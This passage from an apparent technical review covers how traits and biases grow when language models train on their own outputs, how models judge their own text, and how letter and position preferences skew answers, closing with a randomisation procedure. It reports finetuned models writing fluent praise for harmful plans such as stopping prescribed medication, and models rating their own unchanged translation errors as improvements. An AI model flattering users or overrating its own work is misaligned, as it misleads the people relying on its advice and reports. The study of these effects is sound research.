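Traits that grew usually made the text less coherent. In the lucky finetuning run, the trait score reached roughly its maximum, but most responses had become strings of emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies, and one of the misaligned document models repeated the same insult in short, hostile statements. Roe and colleagues argue that this loss of coherence is a natural protection, since people would soon stop using an obviously broken model.

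The protection is weakest under continued DPO, where amplification is most likely. Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most of those runs, although the sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. The models also became less predictable. Roe and colleagues measured this with the branching factor, which estimates how many plausible next tokens a model has at each point in its text. It rose in every run in which the lucky trait grew, and later dropped sharply only in the three runs whose coherence also collapsed. A developer who watched only for falling diversity would have missed the trait's early growth.

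Sycophancy also doesn't fit the idea of natural protection well. In finetuning runs where it persisted, the models wrote fluent praise for harmful plans, such as stopping prescribed medication, and never advised against them. The praise became formulaic, but someone reading a single answer might not notice.

The repeated apologies may also have inflated the hopelessness scores, because the judge may give a high score to a model that keeps apologizing even if it has simply fallen into repetition. Some of the largest rises in hopelessness may therefore reflect this breakdown rather than the trait.

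### Repeating the rare cases

Roe and colleagues then repeated finetuning cases that had shown amplification, changing only the random seeds. In 170 repeats, they kept the seeded model and reran every later step. In another 170, they also retrained the seeded model.

| Trait | Amplified with the same seeded model | Amplified with a retrained seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss, decaying learning rate | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
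| Bliss, constant learning rate | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successes in the first column. For the other traits, only 7 of 110 repeats amplified, so most of their original cases look like sampling accidents. The model seeded with hopelessness seems to have had a real tendency to get worse, and it did so about as often with restarts as without them.

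The near-zero rate in the second column reflects how hard it is to plant a trait with so few examples more than what happens to a trait that is already there. Increasing the hopelessness examples from 14 to 16 moved the seeded model past a trait score of 40, and two more examples moved it past 80. Because the response was so steep, a retrained model often failed to acquire the trait at all, which left nothing to amplify.

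### Political leaning in news text

Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, became more politically biased through repeated plain finetuning on political documents it had written. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the same news task with newer models and compared continuing training with restarting it.

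"Performative" in the title refers to feedback from users. A model that serves one group badly may lose that group's users, so it receives fewer of their prompts and trains on less text of their kind. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues lowered the share of prompts from the disadvantaged group from 40% to 22% over three rounds. In the news task, the disadvantaged group was left-leaning articles and the other group was right-leaning articles.

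A model continued 256-token passages from articles, writing 256 tokens for each. Each round trained the model on 5,000 of these continuations, with no selection among them. After each round, the model continued 1,000 test articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and a classifier labeled each continuation as left- or right-leaning. A neutral model should score about 0.5. As a control, the same loop ran on human-written continuations, with the mix of prompts shifting in the same way.

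| Share of right-leaning continuations, Llama-3.1-8B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, continuing | 0.559 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.714 |
| Own text, restarting | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.648 | 0.649 |
| Human text, continuing | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Human text, restarting | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.609 |

In both loops, the model's own text raised the score more than human text did. By the third round, the difference was 11.6 percentage points when training continued and 4.0 points when it restarted. The continued loop was still climbing, while the restarted one had almost stopped. These figures support the finding that a preference grows further when training continues, but it also grew with restarts. The table gives no spread between repeated runs, so the smaller difference is uncertain.

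Wang and colleagues conclude that user feedback speeds up the growth of bias, especially when training continues, but their results for Llama-2-7B suggest that feedback mattered less than the self-generated text. The score rose from 0.580 to 0.740 when the mix of prompts shifted, to 0.746 when the mix stayed fixed but the prompts were new each round, and to 0.706 when the same prompts were reused. Much of the apparent effect of the shifting mix could therefore come from fresh prompts.

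The paper is also unclear about the starting data. Its main text describes 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, but its appendix gives the larger number to the advantaged group, which is the right-leaning one. If the appendix is correct, the loop extended an imbalance already in the data, whereas if the main text is correct, the preference for right-leaning articles grew even though most of the starting articles were left-leaning.

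The test method may also have inflated the numbers. The training text came from ordinary random sampling, but the test continuations came from deterministic generation, which takes the most probable token each time, so a small shift in probability can flip a whole article from left-leaning to right-leaning.

The bias also grew on a second task, which measured a preference for factual over creative answers. In maths, the accuracy gap between easy school problems and olympiad problems shrank, but overall accuracy also fell. A shrinking gap between groups therefore doesn't show that the loop is healthy when the model is getting worse on both.

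Two further experiments changed the loop. In the first, half of each round's training text came from another model, and the score still rose from 0.616 to 0.718 with continued training. When only a fifth of the text was self-generated, the score jumped in the first round and then drifted down. The second experiment replaced finetuning with DPO and used a detector of incoherent text to pick the better response in each pair. Text quality improved, while the score barely moved, from 0.631 to 0.613 with continued training and to 0.625 with restarts.

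This last result probably did not show the growth that Roe and colleagues found with continued DPO because the pairs were different. Roe and colleagues' pairs always favoured the newer model, so any trait it showed more strongly was also more common among the chosen responses. Wang and colleagues' detector rewarded coherence, which has no obvious link to political leaning, so p_c − p_r in the earlier formula was probably close to zero for the trait they measured.

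### Grammar over ten generations

A preference can also grow when every round restarts from the original model and the kept set is large. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten rounds with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, repeating every condition five times. In each round, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them.

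The language became more regular. In a set of 200 English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% with LLaMA-2, and similar measures rose from 48% to 70% in German and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived until the tenth. Rare sentence patterns also disappeared faster than common ones. Patterns that depend on the context of a conversation, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures.

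A change this consistent across 50,000 passages, five repeats and three languages is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Guo and colleagues attribute it to a bias in the learner. This follows the theory of iterated learning described earlier, in which a chain of learners drifts towards the preferences they all start with. The original model already favours regular patterns, so restarting from it in every round brings that preference back.

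The sampling temperature probably contributed as well. The default was 0.8, which raises the odds of the more probable form to the power 1.25. If a model uses a regular form 90% of the time and an irregular one 10%, sampling at 0.8 changes the shares to about 94% and 6%. If the next model copies those shares exactly and is sampled the same way, they become 97% and 3%. A loop with no explicit selection step can thus still favour its most common outputs. Temperature is not the whole explanation, because the paper reports that another measure, described next, also rose and then fell at a temperature of 1, only later.

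That measure was systematicity, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. It rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so an experiment that stopped after three generations would have shown an improvement.

Guo and colleagues checked whether the early rise in systematicity came from cleaning up inconsistent text. They started another chain from artificial text with completely regular grammar, and systematicity still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. This makes inconsistent starting text an unlikely cause, but noise from the training itself could still be one. Wu, Yang and Sun show in *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts* that repeated self-training in linear regression first removes random error left by the initial fit and later loses the true signal, which also produces a gain followed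 by a loss.

Selection changed the outcome only when it depended on quality. Discarding a random 30% of passages did not affect systematicity. When a larger model kept the best 70%, using tests such as whether a reader could recover the facts in a passage, systematicity was still 0.48 after ten generations. The share of regular English verb forms rose to 71% instead of 87%, so the filter slowed the shift toward regular forms but did not stop it.

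### Falling scores without a measured preference

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, asked why some studies of self-training report improvement and others deterioration. They continued pretraining OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the models' own text for three rounds of one billion tokens each. The models generated this text from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

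Average benchmark scores fell by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt length. In a separate one-round test, the smaller model's training text was filtered by how predictable it was to that model. Keeping only the more, less or moderately predictable text did not raise the model's average score in any of the three cases. GPT-4o compared samples of the generated text with the original training data. For the 7-billion-parameter model with an empty prompt, the generated text won 10.8% of comparisons in the first round and 1.4% in the third.

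Nakamura and colleagues conclude that deterioration is inherent in naive self-training, and that successful methods work because people design pipelines that bring in outside information. Their experiments support the first claim for unfiltered or lightly filtered text, at least over three rounds. They did not test more elaborate pipelines, so the second claim is an inference from other work. Benchmark scores and text quality do not show whether a particular opinion or style was growing, so the study should not count as evidence for or against trait amplification.

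### What accounts for the disagreement

The differences in design are easier to see together.

| Loop | Selection | Starting model each round | Data per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, documents | None | Original | 30 or more documents | Trait grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Newest model always chosen | Previous | 40–160 pairs | Trait usually grew |
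| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Newest model always chosen | Original | 40–600 pairs | Little growth |
| Wang and colleagues, finetuning | None | Previous or original | 5,000 continuations | Bias grew, more when continued |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO | Outside quality score | Previous or original | Not comparable | No growth |
| Guo and colleagues, unfiltered | None | Original | 50,000 passages | Regular forms grew |

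Restarting nearly stopped growth in one set of experiments, slowed it in another and failed to prevent it in the third. A plausible reason is that restarting returns the model to the original's preferences. Each restart therefore weakens a planted superstition, which is foreign to the original model, but renews the preference for regular verb endings, which are familiar to it. Roe and colleagues advise developers to limit how many rounds of DPO build on one another. This makes sense for traits that enter during later training, but offers less protection against habits the original model already has. Their hopelessness runs don't fit this account well, since that trait was rare in the original models and sometimes grew anyway.

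Larger samples make a trait less likely to drift up or down by chance, which fits the change from erratic results with 30 examples to level scores with 1,000. They do not remove a consistent bias in one direction. In the grammar experiment, regular forms still became more common even with 50,000 passages per round.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as growth. The political score rose by 9.0 percentage points with restarts and 15.5 points with continued training. The two scales are not equivalent, but a 15-point threshold would exclude the first rise and barely include the second. Roe and colleagues also apply their rule only from the fourth round on, and the news experiment ended after three. Their finding that traits mostly persist or decay is therefore compatible with slow growth too small to detect with 12 test prompts.

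### When the model judges its own text

In the experiments so far, the model never chose which of its texts to keep. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), described earlier, let it choose. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined how far such judgments can be trusted. It tested six models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, on translation, maths, and writing a text that includes a given list of concepts.

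The models revised their own work up to ten times without any training. At each step, a model criticised its latest answer, rewrote it, and kept the new version only if its own score had improved. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for its output and the true score:

bias = (1/n) × Σ (own score − true score).

Translation scores ran from −25 (very bad) to 0 (perfect). The true score usually came from a learned metric that compares the output with a human translation, and a human rater checked 50 examples for three of the models.

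According to the human rater, none of the three improved measurably over ten revisions of translations from Yoruba into English. Their opinions of themselves did improve, so the self-bias grew:

| Model | Self-bias at the start | Self-bias after ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

One of GPT-4's translations shows how this can happen. The original sentence meant that four-month-old mice that had been diabetic no longer were. GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Over two revisions it changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", and described the rats as "non-diabetic", but left the meaning wrong. The score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

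The revisions did make the text more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate automatic measure. A self-training loop that used the revisions would therefore have taught the model a smoother style along with the same mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also tested the selection step of a self-rewarding loop. Three open models wrote several translations of each sentence, scored them and picked the best. The self-bias of the chosen translation rose with the number of candidates. With 32 candidates instead of one, it increased from 8.8 to 20.9 for LLaMA-2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeek's model.

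Part of that rise would occur with any imperfect judge, even one that doesn't favor its own writing. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error that averages zero, and that quality and error both have standard deviation s. The best-scoring candidate tends to have both higher quality and a higher error than average. Its score overstates its quality by about 0.7s with four candidates and 1.5s with 32. The increase with the number of candidates therefore shows that selection favors candidates the judge overrates, but not that the judge prefers its own style.

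Better evidence for such a preference comes from an experiment in which the models rewrote another system's translations in their own words. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-3.5-Turbo all rated the rewrites too favourably compared with the originals, mainly because the rewrites were worse and the models mistook them for improvements.

In a self-training loop, a judge's random errors can largely cancel over a large kept set, like the wrong votes described earlier, but a stable preference, such as one for a particular phrasing, affects many of the kept texts in the same way. Xu and colleagues expected training on the selected translations to increase the bias further, but they did not train the models on them. Their results therefore cover only the selection step, and the bias's growth over rounds remains a prediction.

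Later self-judging experiments had less uniform results. In the Countdown runs described earlier, a model that judged its own solutions at first accepted more wrong ones, but its judgments then partly recovered and its true success rate kept rising. The judge may have recovered because checking whether an equation reaches a target is much easier than assessing a translation from Yoruba. A model that judges the style of advice or prose can't check it by calculation, and its preferences as a writer and as a judge come from the same parameters.

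Xu and colleagues found that larger model size and external feedback both reduced self-bias, with feedback helping more. Among LLaMA-2 models, self-bias levelled off after the fifth revision in the 70-billion-parameter model but kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. When a separate feedback model marked the location, type and severity of each error without supplying a correction, all three models tested produced translations that improved from one revision to the next. The feedback model had access to a human translation of each sentence, so, like a reference answer in a maths loop, it added information that the translating model did not have.

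## Measuring letter and position preference in one model

Before a loop starts, a developer needs to know how strong the model's letter and position preferences already are. Measuring them requires no training. The developer asks one fixed model the same question several times with the options rearranged, and checks whether the choice follows the text, the letter or the place in the list.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example from Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The question was which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options were heat, light, solar and electrical. With heat listed first, the model answered A, which is correct. It also answered A when electrical, solar or light came first. In those three orders, heat still had 32–44% of the probability, and the option at A had the rest.

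### Why accuracy and letter counts are not enough

A test that used only the original order would have marked the radiator answer as correct. The same problem affects whole benchmarks. Suppose a model answers 80% of two-option questions correctly from their content and chooses A on the other 20%. If half of the right answers are at A, it scores 90%. Its score rises to 100% if every right answer is moved to A and falls to 80% if they are all moved to B. A model with no letter habit that gets 10% of the questions wrong also scores 90%, but its score stays the same wherever the right answers are placed.

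Ok and colleagues call the difference between the best and worst letters the placement range. On benchmarks with at least three options, it averaged 16.7 percentage points.

Counting how often a model chooses each letter is also unreliable if the options appear in only one order. If A is the right answer to 60% of a benchmark's questions, a perfect model chooses A 60% of the time. To solve this problem, the developer can rotate the options, asking each four-option question in four orders so that every option appears once in each position. A model that always chooses by content then chooses each letter equally often, regardless of the answer key.

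### Separating the letter from the place

Most tests move the option texts and leave the labels in the order A, B, C, D. To tell a letter habit from a position habit, a developer has to move the labels as well, as in the earlier example of the moons of Mars. The table shows how each change affects which text a model with only one habit would choose.

| Change to the list | Letter habit | Position habit | Content habit |
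|---|---|---|---|
| Texts move, labels stay | Different text | Different text | Same text |
| Labels move, texts stay | Different text | Same text | Same text |
| Each text moves with its label | Same text | Different text | Same text |

With two options, four prompts cover every combination of text order and label order. A model that always chooses A will choose each position twice and each text twice. The share of A answers minus one half therefore measures the preference for A separately from any preference for a position or a text. The same calculation works for the first position and for either text.

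A developer can also remove the labels by listing the options in a sentence, so that the options differ only in position and content. Each of these changes makes the prompt less like an ordinary multiple-choice question, so the measured strengths may not carry over exactly to the normal format. For example, a list in which B comes before A is unusual, and a model may treat it differently.

### An early measurement of the preference for A

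In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, income and health insurance. These questions have no correct answer for a model, so accuracy couldn't reveal a preference for a letter or position.

They put each question to the models in every possible order, with the labels kept alphabetical. Questions with more than six answers used up to 5,000 orders, and OpenAI's models up to 50. For a question with k answers, they defined

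A-bias = P(A) − 1/k,

where P(A) is the average probability of choosing A over all the orders. A model that follows content has an A-bias of zero.

Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in the others. Because the labels stayed in sequence, A always came first, so this test could not separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore also randomised the position of the option labelled A. The preference for A remained substantial, so at least part of it was for the letter itself. People who answer surveys, by contrast, tend to favour options early in the list.

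Such a preference can mislead researchers who compare models' survey answers with those of human groups to find out whose views the models represent. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population. When averaged over the different answer orders, the responses of models without instruction finetuning were close to uniform. The study is now useful mainly for its method, since it tested older models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3.

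### Order flip rate and positional skew

A-bias measures a model's total lean towards one letter, but very different behaviour can produce the same total. Ok and colleagues split it into two measures. The order flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew measures how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across the letters.

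Suppose a model answers every question in all K rotations of its K options, and let f(r) be the share of all answers that fall on letter r. The spread of its letter choices is the standard deviation

spread = √[(1/K) × Σ (f(r) − 1/K)²].

If the model chooses the same text in every rotation, that text appears once at each letter, so the question adds equally to every letter's count. Only questions that flip can make the counts uneven. If F is the order flip rate and g(r) is the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r, then

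f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides leaves f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K). Every letter's deviation from an even share is F times its deviation among the flipping questions, and therefore

spread = order flip rate × positional skew,

where the positional skew is the standard deviation of g. The equation is exact and needs no reference answers, but every option must appear in every place equally often. Asking four-option questions in their original and reversed orders isn't enough, because an option that starts first would then appear only first and last.

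For example, a model might always choose A on 20% of two-option questions and follow content on the rest. Its content-based answers split evenly between the letters, so A gets 40% of all answers from those questions and 20% from the others, for a total of 60%. The shares of 60% and 40% have a standard deviation of 0.10. The order flip rate is 0.20, and the skew is 0.50 because all the answers to the flipping questions are A. The product of the flip rate and the skew is also 0.10.

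The second model in the table ignores content completely, yet it has the same letter counts.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that always get A | 20% | 60% |
| Questions that always get B | 0% | 40% |
| Questions on which it follows content | 80% | 0% |
| Share of A among all answers | 60% | 60% |
| Order flip rate | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Positional skew | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Spread | 0.10 | 0.10 |

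If the second model always chose A on half of the questions and B on the other half, its skew and spread would both be zero, even though it would still ignore content. Equal letter counts therefore don't rule out answers that depend on letter or position. The calculation also can't distinguish a letter preference from a position preference, because the labels always appear in the same order.

### Results for 41 models

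Ok and colleagues applied the calculation to 41 models with published weights, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. Not every model took every benchmark, which left 446 combinations of model and benchmark. In the main tests, the models wrote no reasoning, and the letter with the highest probability counted as the answer. A conservative statistical test rejected an even spread of letters in nearly two fifths of the combinations.

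The order flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a question that flips must get at least one wrong answer. The flip rate therefore can't exceed K × (1 − accuracy), which is 20% for four-option questions at 95% accuracy. At 75% accuracy or below, this limit has no effect, but the correlation was still −0.88.

Flips occurred mostly on questions where the model's two most probable options had similar probabilities. When Ok and colleagues compared a question that flipped with one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between those options about 85% of the time. The radiator question fits this pattern, with a split as close as 56% to 44%.

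The skew was only weakly related to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.33, and seems to come from a preference for certain letters. Ok and colleagues used 5% of the questions to estimate how much each model favoured each letter regardless of the option it labelled. On the remaining questions, the answers that flipped leaned towards the same letters. The similarity between the two patterns was 0.87 for four-option questions, where 1 means an identical direction, and −0.10 when they scrambled the letters of the estimate.

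Dividing each letter's probability by the model's estimated preference for it reduced the skew by about 36% on average, but the flip rate by only about 2%. Dividing by the scrambled estimate instead increased the skew by about a third. A letter preference therefore mainly affects which letter the model picks when it is undecided, and has much less effect on how many questions flip. This matters for a self-training loop because, according to Ding's theory, undecided questions are also the ones that a common push can move.

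A lower flip rate doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Ok and colleagues also multiplied each option's probabilities in an order and its reverse, then chose the option with the largest product. About a third of the questions that had flipped no longer did. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. This method and the division by letter preferences both lowered a common bias score, the standard deviation of accuracy across letters, from 0.064 to 0.036, so this score doesn't distinguish them. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the flip rate, the skew and accuracy together.

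### Models for which reordering hardly matters

The 41 models gave the same answer whenever they received the same prompt, so every flip came from reordering. Models that sample their answers can flip even when the prompt stays the same. Ok and colleagues measured this in three models with unpublished weights by asking 535 questions in four rotations and repeating the first rotation.

| Model | Order flip rate over four rotations | Answers changed by repeating the same order | Answers changed by reordering |
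|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The last two columns can be compared directly because each is based on two answers. The flip rate is higher because it covers four answers, which have more chances to differ. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated unchanged. The statistical test found no uneven spread of letters in any of the three models.

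GPT-5.6 Terra had a flip rate of 11.6% when the order changed, but it changed its answers almost as often when the order stayed the same. Without those same-order repeats, the flip rate would look like sensitivity to order. Self-training loops usually sample their answers, so the same caution applies to them.

### Training on two options shifts the letters

Training can change a model's letter choices even when the rewards come from an answer key. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions. One version of the training set kept all ten options. Another kept the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, so the only labels were A and B.

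They then gave both versions of each model 1,413 new ten-option questions, with the right answers spread evenly over the letters A to J, and sampled eight answers per question. A model with no preference would choose each letter about 10% of the time. After training on two-option questions, both models chose A and B disproportionately often. After training on ten-option questions, their choices were nearly even. The original models fell in between.

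Guo and colleagues plot the shift without stating its size as a percentage. Accuracy gives a rough idea of the cost:

| Model and training | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on two options | 80.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama, trained on ten options | 77.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2, trained on two options | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2, trained on ten options | 68.7% | 50.1% |

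On ten-option questions, Llama trained on two options scored 6.2 percentage points lower than Llama trained on ten, and Qwen2 scored 3.4 points lower. The letter shift may not explain the whole gap, because the models trained on two options also had less practice rejecting many wrong answers. Testing only on two-option questions would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained on two options did better on those.

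Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same accuracy pattern, though Guo and colleagues report no letter counts for it. Training on two-option questions raised its accuracy on those questions from 81.9% to 86.1%, but raised its accuracy on ten-option questions only from 62.6% to 62.9%. Training the two smaller models on a mix of questions with two to ten options brought their ten-option accuracy to within about one percentage point of the accuracy from training on ten-option questions alone.

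Guo and colleagues conclude that models adapt their letter choices to the options they see in training. The result could also reflect a position habit, because A and B always labeled the first two options. In either case, a developer who measures letter choices before and after a loop should test both times with the number of options used in training and with a different number. Testing with only one number can miss a shift, and changing the number between measurements can produce a difference that the loop didn't cause.

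### Position preference in reward models

Even a reward model that scores one response at a time can favour a response that names the first option in the question. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models for this bias by moving the correct option through the list and measuring how often the models scored the correct answer highest.

One version of the test used options labelled A to D. The other listed the options in a sentence without letters and put the correct one either first or last, so a letter preference couldn't affect the result. The table gives results for GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. All figures are in percentage points, and zero means no effect.

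| Reward model | GSM8K, spread over four labelled places | GSM8K, first–last gap without labels | MMLU, spread over four labelled places | MMLU, first–last gap without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 37.2 | 15.0 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 18.2 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 24.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

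DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favoured the last option, while the other four favoured the first over the last. Rewards also differed by position when the options had no labels, so position alone can affect a reward. On maths, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a much larger effect with labels than without, which could point to a letter preference. But the test without labels left out the middle positions, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

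Position preference depended on the task as much as on the model. Skywork-Llama-8B had almost no position preference on MMLU but one of the largest on maths problems without labels. A developer who tested it only on general knowledge could therefore approve it for a maths loop in which an option's position would influence the rewards.

### Position preference in judges

A judge that compares two responses can also favour the one it sees first. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models as judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Each judge compared the responses in both orders on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and could declare a tie.

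| Judge | First response wins in both orders | Second response wins in both orders | Verdict survives the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

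In the remaining cases, the judge declared a tie in one order but not in the other. Qwen2.5-7B chose the same position in both orders in 49% of comparisons. If a loop used it to pick one response from each pair, presentation order would decide about half of the picks. Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had almost no preference for either position, and GPT-5 slightly favored the second.

The flip rate and the skew need separate measurements. Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured the two positions almost equally, but nearly a third of its verdicts changed when the responses swapped positions. Qwen2.5-7B's preference for the first response, unlike random errors, would cancel over a large kept set only if the loop varied which response came first.

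The preference for the first response was stronger for relevance than for naturalness, and stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one verdict per order, so some of the changed verdicts may be random, as with the repeated questions above. Randomness is less likely to explain the average preference, because the model chose whichever response came first in both orders more than three times as often as it chose whichever came second.

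## Randomising answer position: what it prevents and what it leaves

The layout of training questions can teach a model to favour one letter. If a developer turns pairs of responses into two-option questions and always lists the better response as option A, a model can get every training example right by answering A without reading either response. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test whose questions can have several right answers, suggests that models learn position habits from data with a fixed option order. Claude 3 Haiku's exact-match score fell by 24 points when the options were shuffled.

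The habit of favouring one answer position can also come from the model. In a self-training loop, a model that leans towards A fills the kept set with As, even if the designer has spread the right answers evenly across positions.

Randomising the order of the options for each item solves the designer's problem, because no letter then predicts the preferred answer. To keep the model's own positional habit out of the data, the loop has to randomise the options twice, once for the selection order (their order when the model chooses) and again for the training order (their order in the training example made from that choice).

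### Selection order and training order

The model described earlier always answers A on 20% of two-option questions and follows content on the rest, so 60% of its answers are A. If the options are shuffled before the model selects and the training examples keep that order, 60% of the training targets are also A. Shuffling doesn't prevent this because the model chooses A after the options are shuffled.

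Suppose the developer records the chosen text, shuffles the options again, and uses the text's new letter as the target. Each chosen text lands at A half the time, whatever its letter was before, so 50% of the targets are A. The second shuffle has to be independent of the first, because reversing the selection order every time would turn 60% A targets into 60% B targets.

Reshuffling the answers before training also weakens a position preference the model already has. In supervised finetuning, the average push on A's logit across all questions is proportional to A's share of the targets minus the average probability the model gives A. Suppose the model in the example is unsure of some answers, so this probability is 56%. If training keeps the selection order, A's share is 60%, and the difference of +4 percentage points strengthens the preference. An independent reshuffle lowers A's share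 to 50%, and the difference of −6 points weakens the preference.

The responses still have to be in random order when the model chooses between them. If the longer response always came first, a habit of choosing A would select long responses, and the reshuffle would preserve that preference for length while hiding that it came from the habit of choosing A.

Loops with an answer key need the second shuffle too, because the model picks some correct answers by luck. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) placed the right answers to MMLU questions only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose, and its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. For evaluation, they propose putting right answers more often in the positions where the model seldom guesses.

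Placing correct answers in inverse proportion to a model's guessing rates has a drawback when the model's selections become training targets. Suppose a model guesses A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each. This method puts 14% of the correct answers at A and 29% at each other letter. The model's correct guesses are then spread evenly across the letters, but the answers it knows are not. Shuffling the options again before training evens out both, and the developer doesn't have to estimate the guessing rates first.

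Majority-vote loops that use policy gradients train on the same option order they sample with, because each update changes the probability of a letter in the prompt that produced it. Such a loop has to sample answers with the options in several orders, convert each letter to the text of its option, and take the vote over the texts.

### Keeping only consistent answers

In the example, the reshuffled set has equal letter counts, but the model still chose a fifth of the target texts without regard to content. If each question has one right answer, about half of these targets, or 10% of the whole set, are wrong.

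Asking every question in both orders exposes answers that depend on position. A model that always answers A chooses one text in the first order and the other text in the second. Consistency filtering keeps a question only if the model chooses the same text both times.

| Training set made from 1,000 questions | Examples | Share with target A | Choices that ignored content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection order kept | 1,000 | 60% | 200 |
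| Independent reshuffle | 1,000 | 50% | 200 |
| Consistent answers only, then reshuffled | 800 | 50% | 0 |

The filter is weaker when the model samples its answers. If the model ignores content and answers A with probability q each time, it chooses the same text in both orders with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 48% for q = 0.6. Both texts are equally likely to be chosen this way, so the answers that pass the filter no longer show the preference for A, but nearly half of the guesses still pass. Using more options and more orders makes the filter stricter. A model that picks one of four letters uniformly at random chooses the same text in all four rotations for only one question in 64, on average.

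### A procedure for each round

1. Draw a random selection order for every question, independently of the others. If there is an answer key, move its letters with the texts.
2. Ask the model and record the text it chooses, not the letter.
3. Ask again in at least one other order, and set aside questions on which the chosen text changes.
4. Draw a training order without reference to the selection order, and set the target to the new letter of the chosen text.
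5. In a small set, make the letter counts exactly equal.
6. Repair or remove references to letters and positions in the explanations.
7. Draw new selection and training orders in the next round.

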